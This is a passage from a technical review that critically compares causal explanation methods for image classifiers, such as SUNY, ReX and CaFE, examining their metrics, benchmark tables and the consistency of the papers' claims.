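The two Shapley rows are identical, as they would be for any network. Since E_N(F\*) = 1 − E_S(F \ F\*), the probability lost by removing one more filter equals the probability that filter added to the remaining ones. Averaging over all possible groups therefore gives the same value for necessity and sufficiency. If the program used the whole layer, the two maps would be the same.

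The difference between the maps comes from the shortlists. Filters outside the shortlist stay active during the necessity calculation and inactive during the sufficiency calculation. In the example, the necessity map shows only the wing and the sufficiency map shows only the head. The maps therefore depend heavily on the length of the shortlists, but Xuan and colleagues describe the shortlisted filters only as those with relatively high values.

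### Removing a filter or masking the image

SUNY has two forms. SUNY-filter removes filters by setting their weights to zero and runs the altered network on the original image. SUNY-feature leaves the network unchanged and uses each feature map to mask the image. It enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the image by the map to keep the highlighted area, or by one minus the map to remove it. A pixel where the rescaled map is 0.3 keeps 30% of its brightness in the first case and 70% in the second.

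The identity between necessity and sufficiency is exact only for SUNY-filter, because removing one filter from a network is the same as keeping all the others. With feature maps, multiplying an image by one minus a map's stencil is not the same as multiplying it by the combined stencil of the other maps.

SUNY-feature closely resembles the earlier Score-CAM, which also masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score to set that map's weight. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that Score-CAM already measures sufficiency. They add the necessity test, the shortlists and the averaging over groups.

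Their example maps are appealing. For a photograph that a VGG16 correctly classified as a gull, the head was sufficient and the lower wing necessary. In photographs of kingfishers, the sufficiency maps highlighted the head and neck, which look similar in the two species shown, and the necessity maps highlighted the belly, which differs. The network mistook one belted kingfisher with a clearly visible red belly for a ringed kingfisher, which also has a red belly, and the necessity map highlighted that area. This plausibly explains the mistake, though hiding or recolouring the belly would have tested the explanation more directly.

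CexCNN and SUNY still apply one weight to each whole feature map, so they can highlight places that had no influence, as Grad-CAM does on DiFull. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Grad-CAM highlighted pixels in a part of the image that a VGG-like network could not access.

### Results on ImageNet and CUB

Xuan and colleagues compared SUNY with seven other methods on three networks, using every validation image that the network classified correctly. The other methods included Group-CAM, which resembles Score-CAM but works with groups of feature maps. They blurred pixels to remove them. The table gives what they call the overall score, which is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so higher is better.

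| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CUB, VGG16 | CUB, Inception-v3 | CUB, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY-feature | 0.5462 | 0.5388 | 0.5665 | 0.7073 | 0.6519 | 0.6083 |
| SUNY-filter | 0.5370 | 0.5312 | 0.5532 | 0.7012 | 0.6480 | 0.5931 |
| Score-CAM | 0.5312 | 0.5219 | 0.3898 | 0.7033 | 0.6424 | 0.5355 |
| RISE | 0.5003 | 0.5040 | 0.5629 | 0.7023 | 0.6314 | 0.5996 |
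| Grad-CAM | 0.5015 | 0.5291 | 0.5093 | 0.7059 | 0.6360 | 0.5522 |
| Group-CAM | 0.5080 | 0.5253 | 0.5110 | 0.6915 | 0.6318 | 0.5532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.4878 | 0.5167 | 0.4952 | 0.6951 | 0.6331 | 0.5434 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.4887 | 0.5148 | 0.4951 | 0.6895 | 0.6266 | 0.5431 |
| CexCNN | 0.4864 | 0.5188 | 0.4557 | 0.6760 | 0.6267 | 0.5159 |

SUNY-feature has the best overall score in all six settings. No competitor is nearly as consistent. Score-CAM, for example, is the best of the seven competitors on ImageNet with VGG16 and the worst with ResNet50. But SUNY-feature's lead over the best competitor ranges from 0.001 to 0.015, and changing the fill value has reversed gaps of a similar size in other experiments.

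CexCNN scores below Grad-CAM in all six settings, by between 0.009 and 0.054, and has the lowest score of all nine methods in three of them. Xuan and colleagues ran their competitors' public code and may not have configured CexCNN ideally, but the result is consistent across networks and image sets. Basing the weights on a formal definition of cause evidently does not guarantee a more faithful map than basing them on gradients.

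The separate insertion and deletion scores include several losses for SUNY:

- On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE has a lower deletion AUC than SUNY-feature (0.1303 against 0.1323).
- On CUB with VGG16, Grad-CAM has the highest insertion AUC, at 0.7617, against 0.7591 for SUNY-feature and 0.7556 for SUNY-filter.
- RISE has a better overall score than SUNY-filter with ResNet50 on both image sets.
- Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and RISE all have better overall scores than SUNY-filter on CUB with VGG16.

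*SUNY* reports that both forms beat all competitors on deletion, insertion and overall score "except for VGG16 on CUB". This was true of the first version in 2023, which covered only VGG16 and Inception-v3. Xuan and colleagues later added ResNet50 and kept the sentence, although the new results contradict it. They write more accurately in the 2024 workshop version, whose main table includes only the SUNY-feature form, that SUNY "equals or exceeds baselines in most comparisons". It wins ten of the twelve comparisons on insertion and deletion.

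It is also unclear which weighting rule produced SUNY's reported scores. In the first version of the paper, SUNY divided each group's effect equally among its members instead of using Shapley values. The two rules can give quite different weights. Suppose removing filter C halves the probability and removing filter D has no effect, so removing both also halves it. Equal division credits D with 0.25 for this group, while the Shapley value gives it zero. Yet all 24 scores for the two forms of SUNY on VGG16 and Inception-v3 are the same in both versions, to four decimal places. Two different rules would be unlikely to produce identical scores.

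### What the two maps contribute

The workshop version also scores the necessity and sufficiency maps separately. The necessity map has a worse overall score than the best competitor in all six settings. The sufficiency map is also worse in five, and is narrowly better in the sixth, CUB with Inception-v3 (0.6434 against 0.6424). On VGG16 and Inception-v3, the sufficiency map's insertion AUC is within 0.001 of Score-CAM's on both image sets, so the shortlists and Shapley values made almost no difference there. On ResNet50, its insertion AUC is clearly higher than Score-CAM's (0.692 against 0.622 on ImageNet).

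SUNY's advantage therefore depends on combining the maps. On ImageNet with VGG16, the combined map scores 0.546, against 0.498 for necessity alone and 0.525 for sufficiency alone. The two maps may contain complementary information, as Xuan and colleagues believe, or averaging almost any two reasonable maps may help by cancelling some of their errors. Merging two standard maps, such as those of RISE and Grad-CAM, would have been a useful control. Xuan and colleagues also give no formula for merging the two maps into the single pixel ranking that insertion and deletion require.

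SUNY-feature scores better than SUNY-filter on both insertion and deletion in all six settings. This is some evidence for masking the image over cutting filters, but both metrics favour masking because they also hide parts of the image. However, SUNY-filter has a larger share of its map inside a human-drawn box around the object in all six settings, though by only 0.02 percentage points in one.

### Scores that depend on the size of the map

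Xuan and colleagues also introduced measures of their own. Their necessity and sufficiency scores are

N = [p(I) − p(I ⊙ (1 − map))] / [p(I) × size]

S = p(I ⊙ map) / [p(I) × size]

where I is the image, ⊙ multiplies it by the map pixel by pixel, and size is the fraction of pixels with a value other than zero. Apart from the division by size, these are E_N and E_S applied to the finished map. SUNY chooses its weights using the same quantities, so a good result is weak evidence. Even so, on CUB with VGG16, the only setting they report, they claim only that SUNY beats most of the seven competitors.

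Dividing by size can give a higher score to a map that misses most of the evidence. Suppose one map covers 40% of the image, and removing that area lowers the class probability from 0.8 to 0.2. Its necessity score is 0.75 / 0.4 ≈ 1.9. Another map covers 10%, and removing that area lowers the probability only to 0.6, but its score is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. A pixel scored 0.001 also counts as much toward the map's size as one scored 1, so setting the faintest values to zero can raise the score a lot while barely changing the masked image.

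To compute the saliency attack score, the program adds random noise to the highlighted area, in proportion to the map, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. The score is the share of images for which it changes, again divided by the average size of the maps. The appendix to *SUNY* gives the variance of the noise as 0.03, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The table compares this score with two others on ImageNet with VGG16.

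| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Saliency attack score | Share of the map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY-feature | 0.546 | 2.05 | 65.6% |
| SUNY-filter | 0.537 | 1.66 | 65.6% |
| Score-CAM | 0.531 | 0.53 | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.502 | 0.96 | 57.7% |
| CexCNN | 0.486 | 1.63 | 65.2% |

Of the seven competitors, Score-CAM ranks best on insertion minus deletion and worst on the attack score, while CexCNN ranks the other way round. The attack score therefore measures something quite different, which may well be map size. Xuan and colleagues don't report the two parts of the ratio separately, so readers can't tell whether a method scored well because its maps identified the important pixels or because they were small.

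### Stability remains untested

The attack adds noise to the image and tests whether the prediction changes, not whether the map does. Neither the main paper nor its appendix measures how stable SUNY's maps are under input noise. SUNY passes the parameter-randomisation test, but that test changes the network rather than the input, and the result rests on a single example image.

In *CausAdv*, Debbi claims that filter removal produces more stable maps than gradient-based methods do, but supports this only with example images. The claim is plausible because Debbi computes the filter scores once per class, on the image that the network classifies most confidently, and reuses them as the filters' weights for other images. Noise can therefore change the filters' responses but not their weights, as with the causal-graph method.

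Reusing the weights is reasonable only if the same filters matter for every image of a class, which Debbi's experiments suggest is partly true. Debbi compared the filter effects for each of 6,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs with those for the model images of all 1,000 classes. The correct class was among the five best matches for 4,211 photographs (70%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance). For the other 30%, at least five classes matched better than the correct one, so a map with fixed weights may be stable but not faithful for these photographs.

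### Finding what activates a feature in a vision transformer

Work on vision transformers has also moved towards different internal units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a layer's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes features z = ReLU(W(h − b)) from the activations h, then reconstructs h from z. A penalty on the sum of the features keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

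Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this can mislead, because attention moves information between patches. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but their method, CaFE, attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature is active only when such pills appear with a frowning face.

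CaFE explains a feature's activation by using an ordinary attribution method to find the patches responsible. The default is AttnLRP, which distributes the activation backwards through the network using rules adapted to attention. Han and colleagues also tried Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Applying these methods to a feature instead of a class does not make them causal. Han and colleagues intervene only in the evaluation, where they test how well the attribution scores predict which patches will activate the feature.

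Han and colleagues tested the predictions by inserting patches into a blank image and tracking the feature's activation instead of a class probability. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions. Patches ranked by CaFE restored the activation much faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods. They report the results as curves without exact values, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with SUNY's.

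They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that CaFE identified. Such features were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. Using this count means assuming that CaFE is right whenever the two disagree. The insertion curves support that assumption on average but not for each feature, and they test only whether the top-ranked patches are sufficient. Deleting the pills and the face separately would show whether the "Despair" feature depends on both.

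## Smallest sufficient sets of pixels: ReX

ReX treats the classifier as a black box, whereas CexCNN and SUNY need access to a network's filters. ReX hides parts of the image, runs the classifier, and records only whether the top class stays the same. It produces a map in the process, but its main output is a set of pixels that is enough by itself for the classifier to return the original class.

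### Causes in one particular photograph

The idea comes from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event, such as last night's forest fire, rather than what tends to cause fires. Under Halpern's current definition, a set of facts caused an outcome if (1) the facts and the outcome both occurred, (2) changing the facts, possibly while holding some other things at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome, and (3) no smaller part of the set meets condition 2. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match is enough to burn the forest. The cause is the pair of matches, because the forest would still have burned if only one had been dropped.

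Chockler and Halpern adapted the theory to image classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). In ReX's version, every pixel is either visible or hidden, and an explanation is a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

1. The classifier returns the original class when only these pixels are visible.
2. No smaller part of the set has the same effect.

Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX's definition of an explanation matches Halpern's definition of a cause. Oddly, the event explained in their proof is the classifier's failure to recognise, say, a bus when the whole image is hidden. The explanation is a set of pixels whose being hidden causes that failure. If we apply Halpern's definition to the original photograph instead, a cause of the label "bus" is a minimal set of pixels such that hiding them makes the classifier drop the label. Those pixels are necessary for the label, whereas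 ReX looks for a sufficient set.

A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. Suppose a photograph of a bus has four regions. The rear wheel alone is enough for the classifier to label the image "bus", the front wheel and the windscreen are enough together, and the sky contributes nothing. If each region counts as one unit, the rear wheel has a responsibility of 1, the front wheel and the windscreen have 1/2 each, and the sky has 0.

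The older definition behind CexCNN, 1/(k + 1), would give the rear wheel, front wheel and windscreen 1/2 each, because removing any of them matters only after one other region has been removed. The published pseudocode for ReX contains this older formula. But the accompanying worked example gives 0.5 each to two regions that the classifier needs together, which fits only the new definition, since the older one would give each of them 1.

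### Why an exact answer is out of reach

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier. Checking that it is minimal is much harder, because a set covering 3.3% of the image has about 1,670 pixels, and the number of its subsets has about 500 digits.

Removing one pixel at a time cannot replace testing all these subsets, because a classifier can lose a class and then regain it. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A ResNet50 recognised a ladybird from a small set of pixels in a photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. Given the whole photograph, the ResNet50 again answered "ladybird".

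Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. In such problems, a "no" has a short proof, here a smaller set that also works, but no known method always confirms a "yes" quickly. They take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and construct a classifier on n pixels that returns the class if exactly one of two statements is true: the formula holds, or every pixel is visible. If the formula has no solution, only the full set of pixels returns the class, so the full set is minimal. If the formula has a solution, either a smaller set also returns the class or the full set fails to. A quick way to check explanations would therefore also quickly check that a formula has no solution, which is a well-known hard problem. The proof covers arbitrary classifiers, so checking may still be easier for ordinary photographs.

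### How ReX searches

ReX therefore settles for an approximation. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into four rectangles at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15 combinations, or 14 without the full image, whose class the program already knows.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest successful combination that needs it.
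4. It takes the successful combination with the smallest area and cuts its rectangles into four again. If the class needs two rectangles together, the program keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four rectangles have the same responsibility.
6. It shares each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels, so a small rectangle gives each pixel more than a large one does.
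7. It repeats all this from 20 random starting cuts, averages the results and ranks the pixels.
8. It hides the whole image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

The last step comes from DeepCover, an earlier tool that ranked pixels with formulas software engineers use to locate bugs. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) introduced the tool.

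ReX limits the number of classifier runs by discarding most of the image early. If every cut produced equal quarters and one quarter was always enough, seven rounds would shrink the image to fewer than 10 pixels. Twenty starting cuts would then take 7 × 14 × 20 = 1,960 classifier runs. RISE also needs thousands of runs, but it picks its masks in advance, while ReX uses each result to choose what to hide next.

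Averaging over several starting cuts corrects for unlucky ones. If an object sits where the four rectangles meet, the classifier may need all four to recognize it, and that cut then doesn't help locate the important pixels. Chockler and colleagues also assume that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. They concede that this could fail, for instance on images altered to fool the classifier, but they haven't seen it happen in practice.

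The default settings can also hide alternatives. In the bus example, the program would continue with the rear wheel and drop the combination of front wheel and windscreen. Another starting cut might favour that combination, so the average over several cuts can still include both. Chockler and colleagues show this for a real photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. The map had two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 starting cuts, the peak at the rear tyre dominated, but the other was still present.

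### Results on three networks

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on a ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) and the large version of ConvNeXt. They used VOC2012, ECSSD, a small version of ImageNet, and a "Photobombing" set of their own, made of ImageNet photographs with black patches that don't change the class. To measure explanation size, they put every competing method's map through ReX's last step. The table gives the average percentage of the image that the classifier needed.

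| Network | Image set | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE | GradientShap | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VOC2012 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 38.9 | 77.4 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 66.9 |
| ResNet50 | Photobombing | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 66.0 |
| ResNet50 | ECSSD | 4.2 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 72.6 |
| ViT | VOC2012 | 22.1 | 71.5 | 27.7 | 40.5 | 50.2 | 66.9 |
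| ViT | ImageNet | 16.9 | 62.8 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| ViT | Photobombing | 14.0 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 37.3 | 51.7 |
| ViT | ECSSD | 20.1 | 67.4 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 61.9 |
| ConvNeXt | VOC2012 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 22.7 | 57.4 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 43.6 |
| ConvNeXt | Photobombing | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 38.3 |
| ConvNeXt | ECSSD | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 24.3 | 56.2 |

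ReX finds the smallest sets in all twelve settings. Chockler and colleagues give a typical size of 3% to 5%, which is right for the two convolutional networks but not for the transformer. The next table gives insertion and deletion AUCs, divided by the classifier's confidence on the full image.

| Network | Image set | Insertion: ReX | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: LIME | Deletion: ReX | Deletion: GradientShap | Deletion: KernelSHAP |
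|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VOC2012 | 1.222 | 1.049 | 0.963 | 0.215 | 0.065 | 0.194 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 1.110 | 1.006 | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.098 | 0.265 |
| ResNet50 | Photobombing | 1.048 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.295 | 0.114 | 0.261 |
| ResNet50 | ECSSD | 1.218 | 1.023 | 1.002 | 0.221 | 0.098 | 0.237 |
| ViT | VOC2012 | 0.699 | 0.247 | 0.719 | 0.138 | 0.055 | 0.258 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.294 | 0.726 | 0.202 | 0.092 | 0.352 |
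| ViT | Photobombing | 0.688 | 0.303 | 0.737 | 0.207 | 0.097 | 0.367 |
| ViT | ECSSD | 0.729 | 0.273 | 0.739 | 0.148 | 0.069 | 0.319 |
| ConvNeXt | VOC2012 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.810 | 0.206 | 0.100 | 0.292 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.349 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| ConvNeXt | Photobombing | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.317 | 0.219 | 0.468 |
| ConvNeXt | ECSSD | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.716 | 0.208 | 0.099 | 0.298 |

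ReX has the best insertion score in seven of the twelve settings. LIME scores higher on all four image sets with the transformer, and both LIME and Grad-CAM score higher on the Photobombing images with ConvNeXt. The differences are small, but they contradict the abstract's claim that ReX outperforms other black-box tools on standard quality measures. The discussion of the transformer results mentions one narrow loss to LIME, 0.73 against 0.72 on ECSSD, but describes these insertion scores as overlap with the human outline. The actual overlaps are 0.55 for LIME and 0.53 for ReX.

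A method can find the smallest sufficient sets and still score worse than another on insertion, because the insertion curve continues after the original class becomes the top prediction. On the transformer, ReX may recover the original class with fewer pixels, while LIME's pixel ranking raises the confidence faster after that point.

Which method overlaps more with human outlines depends on the dataset. On ECSSD with the ResNet50, 66.5% of Grad-CAM's sufficient set lies inside the outline, against 62.1% of ReX's. With ConvNeXt, the figures are 68.5% and 57.2%. On VOC2012 with the ResNet50, ReX leads by 64.3% to 32.0%. Objects seem to be smaller in VOC2012, which would lower every method's overlap, yet ReX's overlap is slightly higher there than on ECSSD, while Grad-CAM's is less than half its ECSSD figure. Chockler and colleagues don't explain this difference, so ReX's large lead on VOC2012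 needs checking.

The Photobombing images provide better evidence for ReX, because a black patch should contribute nothing to the class. With the ResNet50, 97.4% of ReX's set lies outside the patch, compared with 89.2% for LIME and 85.1% for Grad-CAM. ReX also has the highest share outside the patch with the other two networks, at 95.5% and 97.5%.

On an Nvidia A40 graphics card, Grad-CAM makes a map almost instantly, the other gradient methods take about 3 seconds, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. Extracting a sufficient set brings the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and 4 for Grad-CAM. ReX is therefore fast for a black-box method, but Grad-CAM produces a sufficient set sooner if the user has access to the network's internals.

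### How fair is the comparison?

Putting every map through the same extraction step is reasonable, since none of the other tools produces a sufficient set. But ReX's search already uses the test that the extraction step applies, which is to hide pixels and check whether the top class stays the same. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap divide a change in the class score among the pixels, and neither tries to find the fewest pixels that preserve the class. ReX's smaller sets show that its search works, but they are weaker evidence that its map is more faithful in general.

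Chockler and colleagues ran all the tools with default settings, which seem to have hurt KernelSHAP badly. A random order of pixels is as good as its reverse, so it should have equal insertion and deletion AUCs when both tests use the same fill value. KernelSHAP's two scores are within 0.01 of each other in all twelve experiments. On ImageNet with the ResNet50, for example, they are 0.255 and 0.265. Chockler and colleagues suggest that explaining images is "not a natural fit" for the method. A simpler explanation may be that KernelSHAP, with its default settings, tested too few combinations of pixels to rank them usefully.

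Grad-CAM has a similar problem on the transformer. It needs 62.8% of the image on ImageNet, and on all four image sets it needs more than the apparently random KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps. Using it on a transformer requires choosing a layer and arranging the patches back into a grid, and Chockler and colleagues don't report how they did this. An unsuitable choice could explain the result.

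Grad-CAM's poor result on the transformer could also reflect a real weakness. Kelly and Chockler found that Grad-CAM needed about 2,561 pixels on a ResNet50 but 30,465, or 61% of the image, on Swin_t, another transformer. Schinagl and colleagues also ranked it last on a vision transformer. Even so, ReX's margin over Grad-CAM on the transformer shouldn't count for much until someone repeats the test with several layers.

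### Should a low deletion score count?

ReX never has the lowest deletion AUC. GradientShap has the lowest in eleven of the twelve settings, and NoiseTunnel, which averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image, has the lowest in the twelfth. ReX's AUC is much higher than the lowest, for example 0.340 against 0.098 on ImageNet with the ResNet50.

Chockler and colleagues respond that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation. On a photograph of starfish, ReX has an insertion score of 0.97 and a deletion score of 0.32. The map has four peaks, and each yields a separate set of pixels that is sufficient for "starfish". Deleting one set leaves three others, so the classifier continues to predict "starfish" through much of the deletion. On a photograph of a bison, where the map has a single peak, the deletion score is 0.10. They argue that a map of an image like the starfish one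 can have a low deletion score only if it loses the information about the other sets, so that the order of deletion is close to random after the first set.

A small example shows that they are partly right. Suppose an image has eight equal parts: two halves of starfish A, two halves of starfish B, and four parts of sand. The classifier gives "starfish" a score of 1 if both halves of either animal are visible, and 0 otherwise.

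| Order of the first four parts | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 0.8125 | 0.3125 |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 |

The order that starts with one whole starfish is the best possible for insertion but not for deletion, so a mediocre deletion score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. However, the order with the better deletion score contains information about where both starfish are, because it damages both as early as possible.

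Judging by the tables, random damage alone also does not seem to explain GradientShap's low deletion scores. On ImageNet with the ResNet50, KernelSHAP's apparently random order scores 0.265, nearly three times GradientShap's score. ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE all do worse than KernelSHAP there, with ReX at 0.340, and ReX also does worse on VOC2012 and the Photobombing images. These four methods tend to produce compact regions, and removing a compact region may leave the rest of the object recognizable, while scattered holes damage all of it.

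In *AgroVisNet*, a study of plant disease, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) found the same pattern with a proper random control. They trained a small network on photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants and tested Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, using a blurred fill.

| Order of pixels | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
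| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Both maps did worse than random order on deletion and better on insertion. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing the highlighted part leaves much of the evidence. This is plausible and supports Chockler and colleagues' point that deletion can penalise a reasonable map. But the maps beat random order on insertion by only 0.02 to 0.03, and the random control used 50 images while the maps used 200. The result also doesn't show that the maps are good, since they may have missed evidence that the network relies on.

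In both studies, the researchers discounted deletion when their maps did badly on it. They may be right, but they should have a reason other than their own results for ignoring a metric. Earlier work makes that case harder to make for ReX. In 2019, Sun and colleagues, who included three of the four researchers behind the ReX paper, counted how many pixels they had to hide, in order of rank, before the class changed. Their method, DeepCover, needed no more than 2% of the pixels for 60% of the images, half as many as its closest rival, and the team presented this as a success. An image with several sufficient sets would distort that test in the same way as it distorts deletion AUC.

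The theory behind ReX gives no reason to prefer insertion either. Under Halpern's definition, the cause of the label on the original photograph is a set of pixels whose removal changes the label, which is what deletion tests for. Kelly and Chockler later added necessity to ReX with "complete" explanations, sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary.

Chockler and colleagues support the starfish argument with only two examples, the starfish and the bison. Researchers could test it directly with the extension of ReX described in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), which searches different parts of an image for separate sufficient sets. They could group images by the number of sets and compare deletion scores within each group. If the argument is right, ReX's disadvantage should shrink or disappear on images with only one set. Medical scans may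 suit this test, since *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that multiple explanations don't occur in its datasets.

### Consistency is not stability

Chockler and colleagues call ReX's performance "very consistent", meaning that its scores are consistent across images and datasets. They don't add noise to an image and measure how much the map or the sufficient set changes. Kelly and Chockler describe ReX and LIME as slightly more stable than Grad-CAM, based on the spread of explanation sizes across images.

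ReX's map and its sufficient set might well differ in stability. The map averages 20 searches, which should smooth out some small disturbances. The set depends on which peak in the map is highest, so if the peaks on two starfish are nearly equal, a little noise could move the set from one starfish to the other. The pass-or-fail test may also be fragile, as suggested by the example in which a few extra pixels changed the classifier's label from ladybird to newt. Running ReX on noisy copies of the same images, with several random seeds, would measure how stable the map and the set are.

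### What a very small set means

A sufficient set of pixels keeps the class in first place, but the classifier may be far less confident than it was about the full image. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. Given only a tiny sufficient set, its confidence was 0.04, which was still the highest among the 1,000 classes.

ReX's advantage nearly disappeared when the sufficient sets of pixels also had to be necessary and give the same confidence as the full image. Averaged over three networks and three image datasets, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image for ReX and about 14% for LIME, but sets that met all three conditions covered 53% for ReX, 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM. The confidence had to match to four decimal places, which may require a great many pixels under any ranking, so this test may be too coarse to distinguish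 the methods.

The size of the set also depends heavily on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Family | Average size of the sufficient set |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA, a family of very large vision transformers | 5.4% to 7.0% |
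| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The networks also relied on different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for sets with no pixels in common and 1 for identical sets. The average overlap between the best networks of each family was only 0.14 to 0.30 on photographs that all of them classified correctly. Sets for wrong answers were 2.6 percentage points larger than sets for right ones.

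They point out that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution. A network that handles mostly blank images well will still give the same classification after ReX has hidden more pixels, so its set will be smaller. The size therefore reflects both where the evidence is and how the network responds to blank areas. The fill value matters too, and *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to brain scans, acknowledges that it is debatable what counts as a meaningful way to hide something.

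Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Carter, Jain and colleagues found related evidence with a different search method in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). Networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident when 95% of the image was hidden and people could see nothing meaningful in the rest. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the image were enough for both training and testing. A very small sufficient set can thus correctly show what the network needs and also be a sign of a problem with the network. Sun and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that a smaller explanation isn't necessarily better, partly because people prefer some redundancy.

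## Learned effect estimates and generated changes to the image

ReX runs the classifier many times for each photograph, mostly on images that are largely blank. Some causal methods need less computation because they estimate effects in advance. Others keep the image realistic, either by filling the hidden part with plausible content or by editing a property such as fur colour.

### The average effect of one pixel

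Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate what a network's output would be, on average, if someone set input i to the value α in every image. Their causal attribution is

ACE_i(α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − R_i,

where R_i is the mean of the first term over all the values that the input can take. An input whose value makes no difference on average therefore gets zero.

The direct way to compute the first term is to put α into pixel i of every training image, run the network on each and average the outputs. To avoid so many runs, they use a second-order Taylor approximation:

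E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H Σ)

Here μ is the mean image with pixel i set to α, H contains the network's second derivatives at μ, and Σ contains the covariances of the pixels, with zeros for pixel i. Suppose f = x1 × x2², where x1 is set to α and x2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Running f on the means gives 0 for every α. The second term adds ½ × 2α × 1 = α, which is the correct mean of f. For an MNIST network with four hidden layers, another shortcut reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

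The approximation may be poor for common image classifiers. In a network with only ReLU units, each logit is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The estimate is then the logit for the mean image, a blur of many photographs, with one pixel changed.

Averaging can also hide a real effect. Suppose f = x1 × x2, and each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Setting either input to either value leaves the average output at 0, so both inputs have an estimated average effect of 0, even though flipping either one always reverses the output's sign. A pixel's effects might cancel in the same way when objects appear in different places and against different backgrounds.

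Chattopadhyay and colleagues see it as an advantage that an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs in the same example. For f = a × b and a reference point of (2, 2), the Integrated Gradients score for a is about 3.5 at the point (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100). They call this misleading because a is 3 both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, so a score meant to explain a particular example should differ between them.

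No experiment tested the causal method on an image classifier. The MNIST experiment explained a network that draws digits, and the comparison with Integrated Gradients used only flight recordings and artificial sequences. In the sequences, the first three values determined the class. The causal scores for these values were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Replacing the third value with noise changed none of a million predictions, which supports the causal score of 0. But replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9, so Integrated Gradients ranked those two better.

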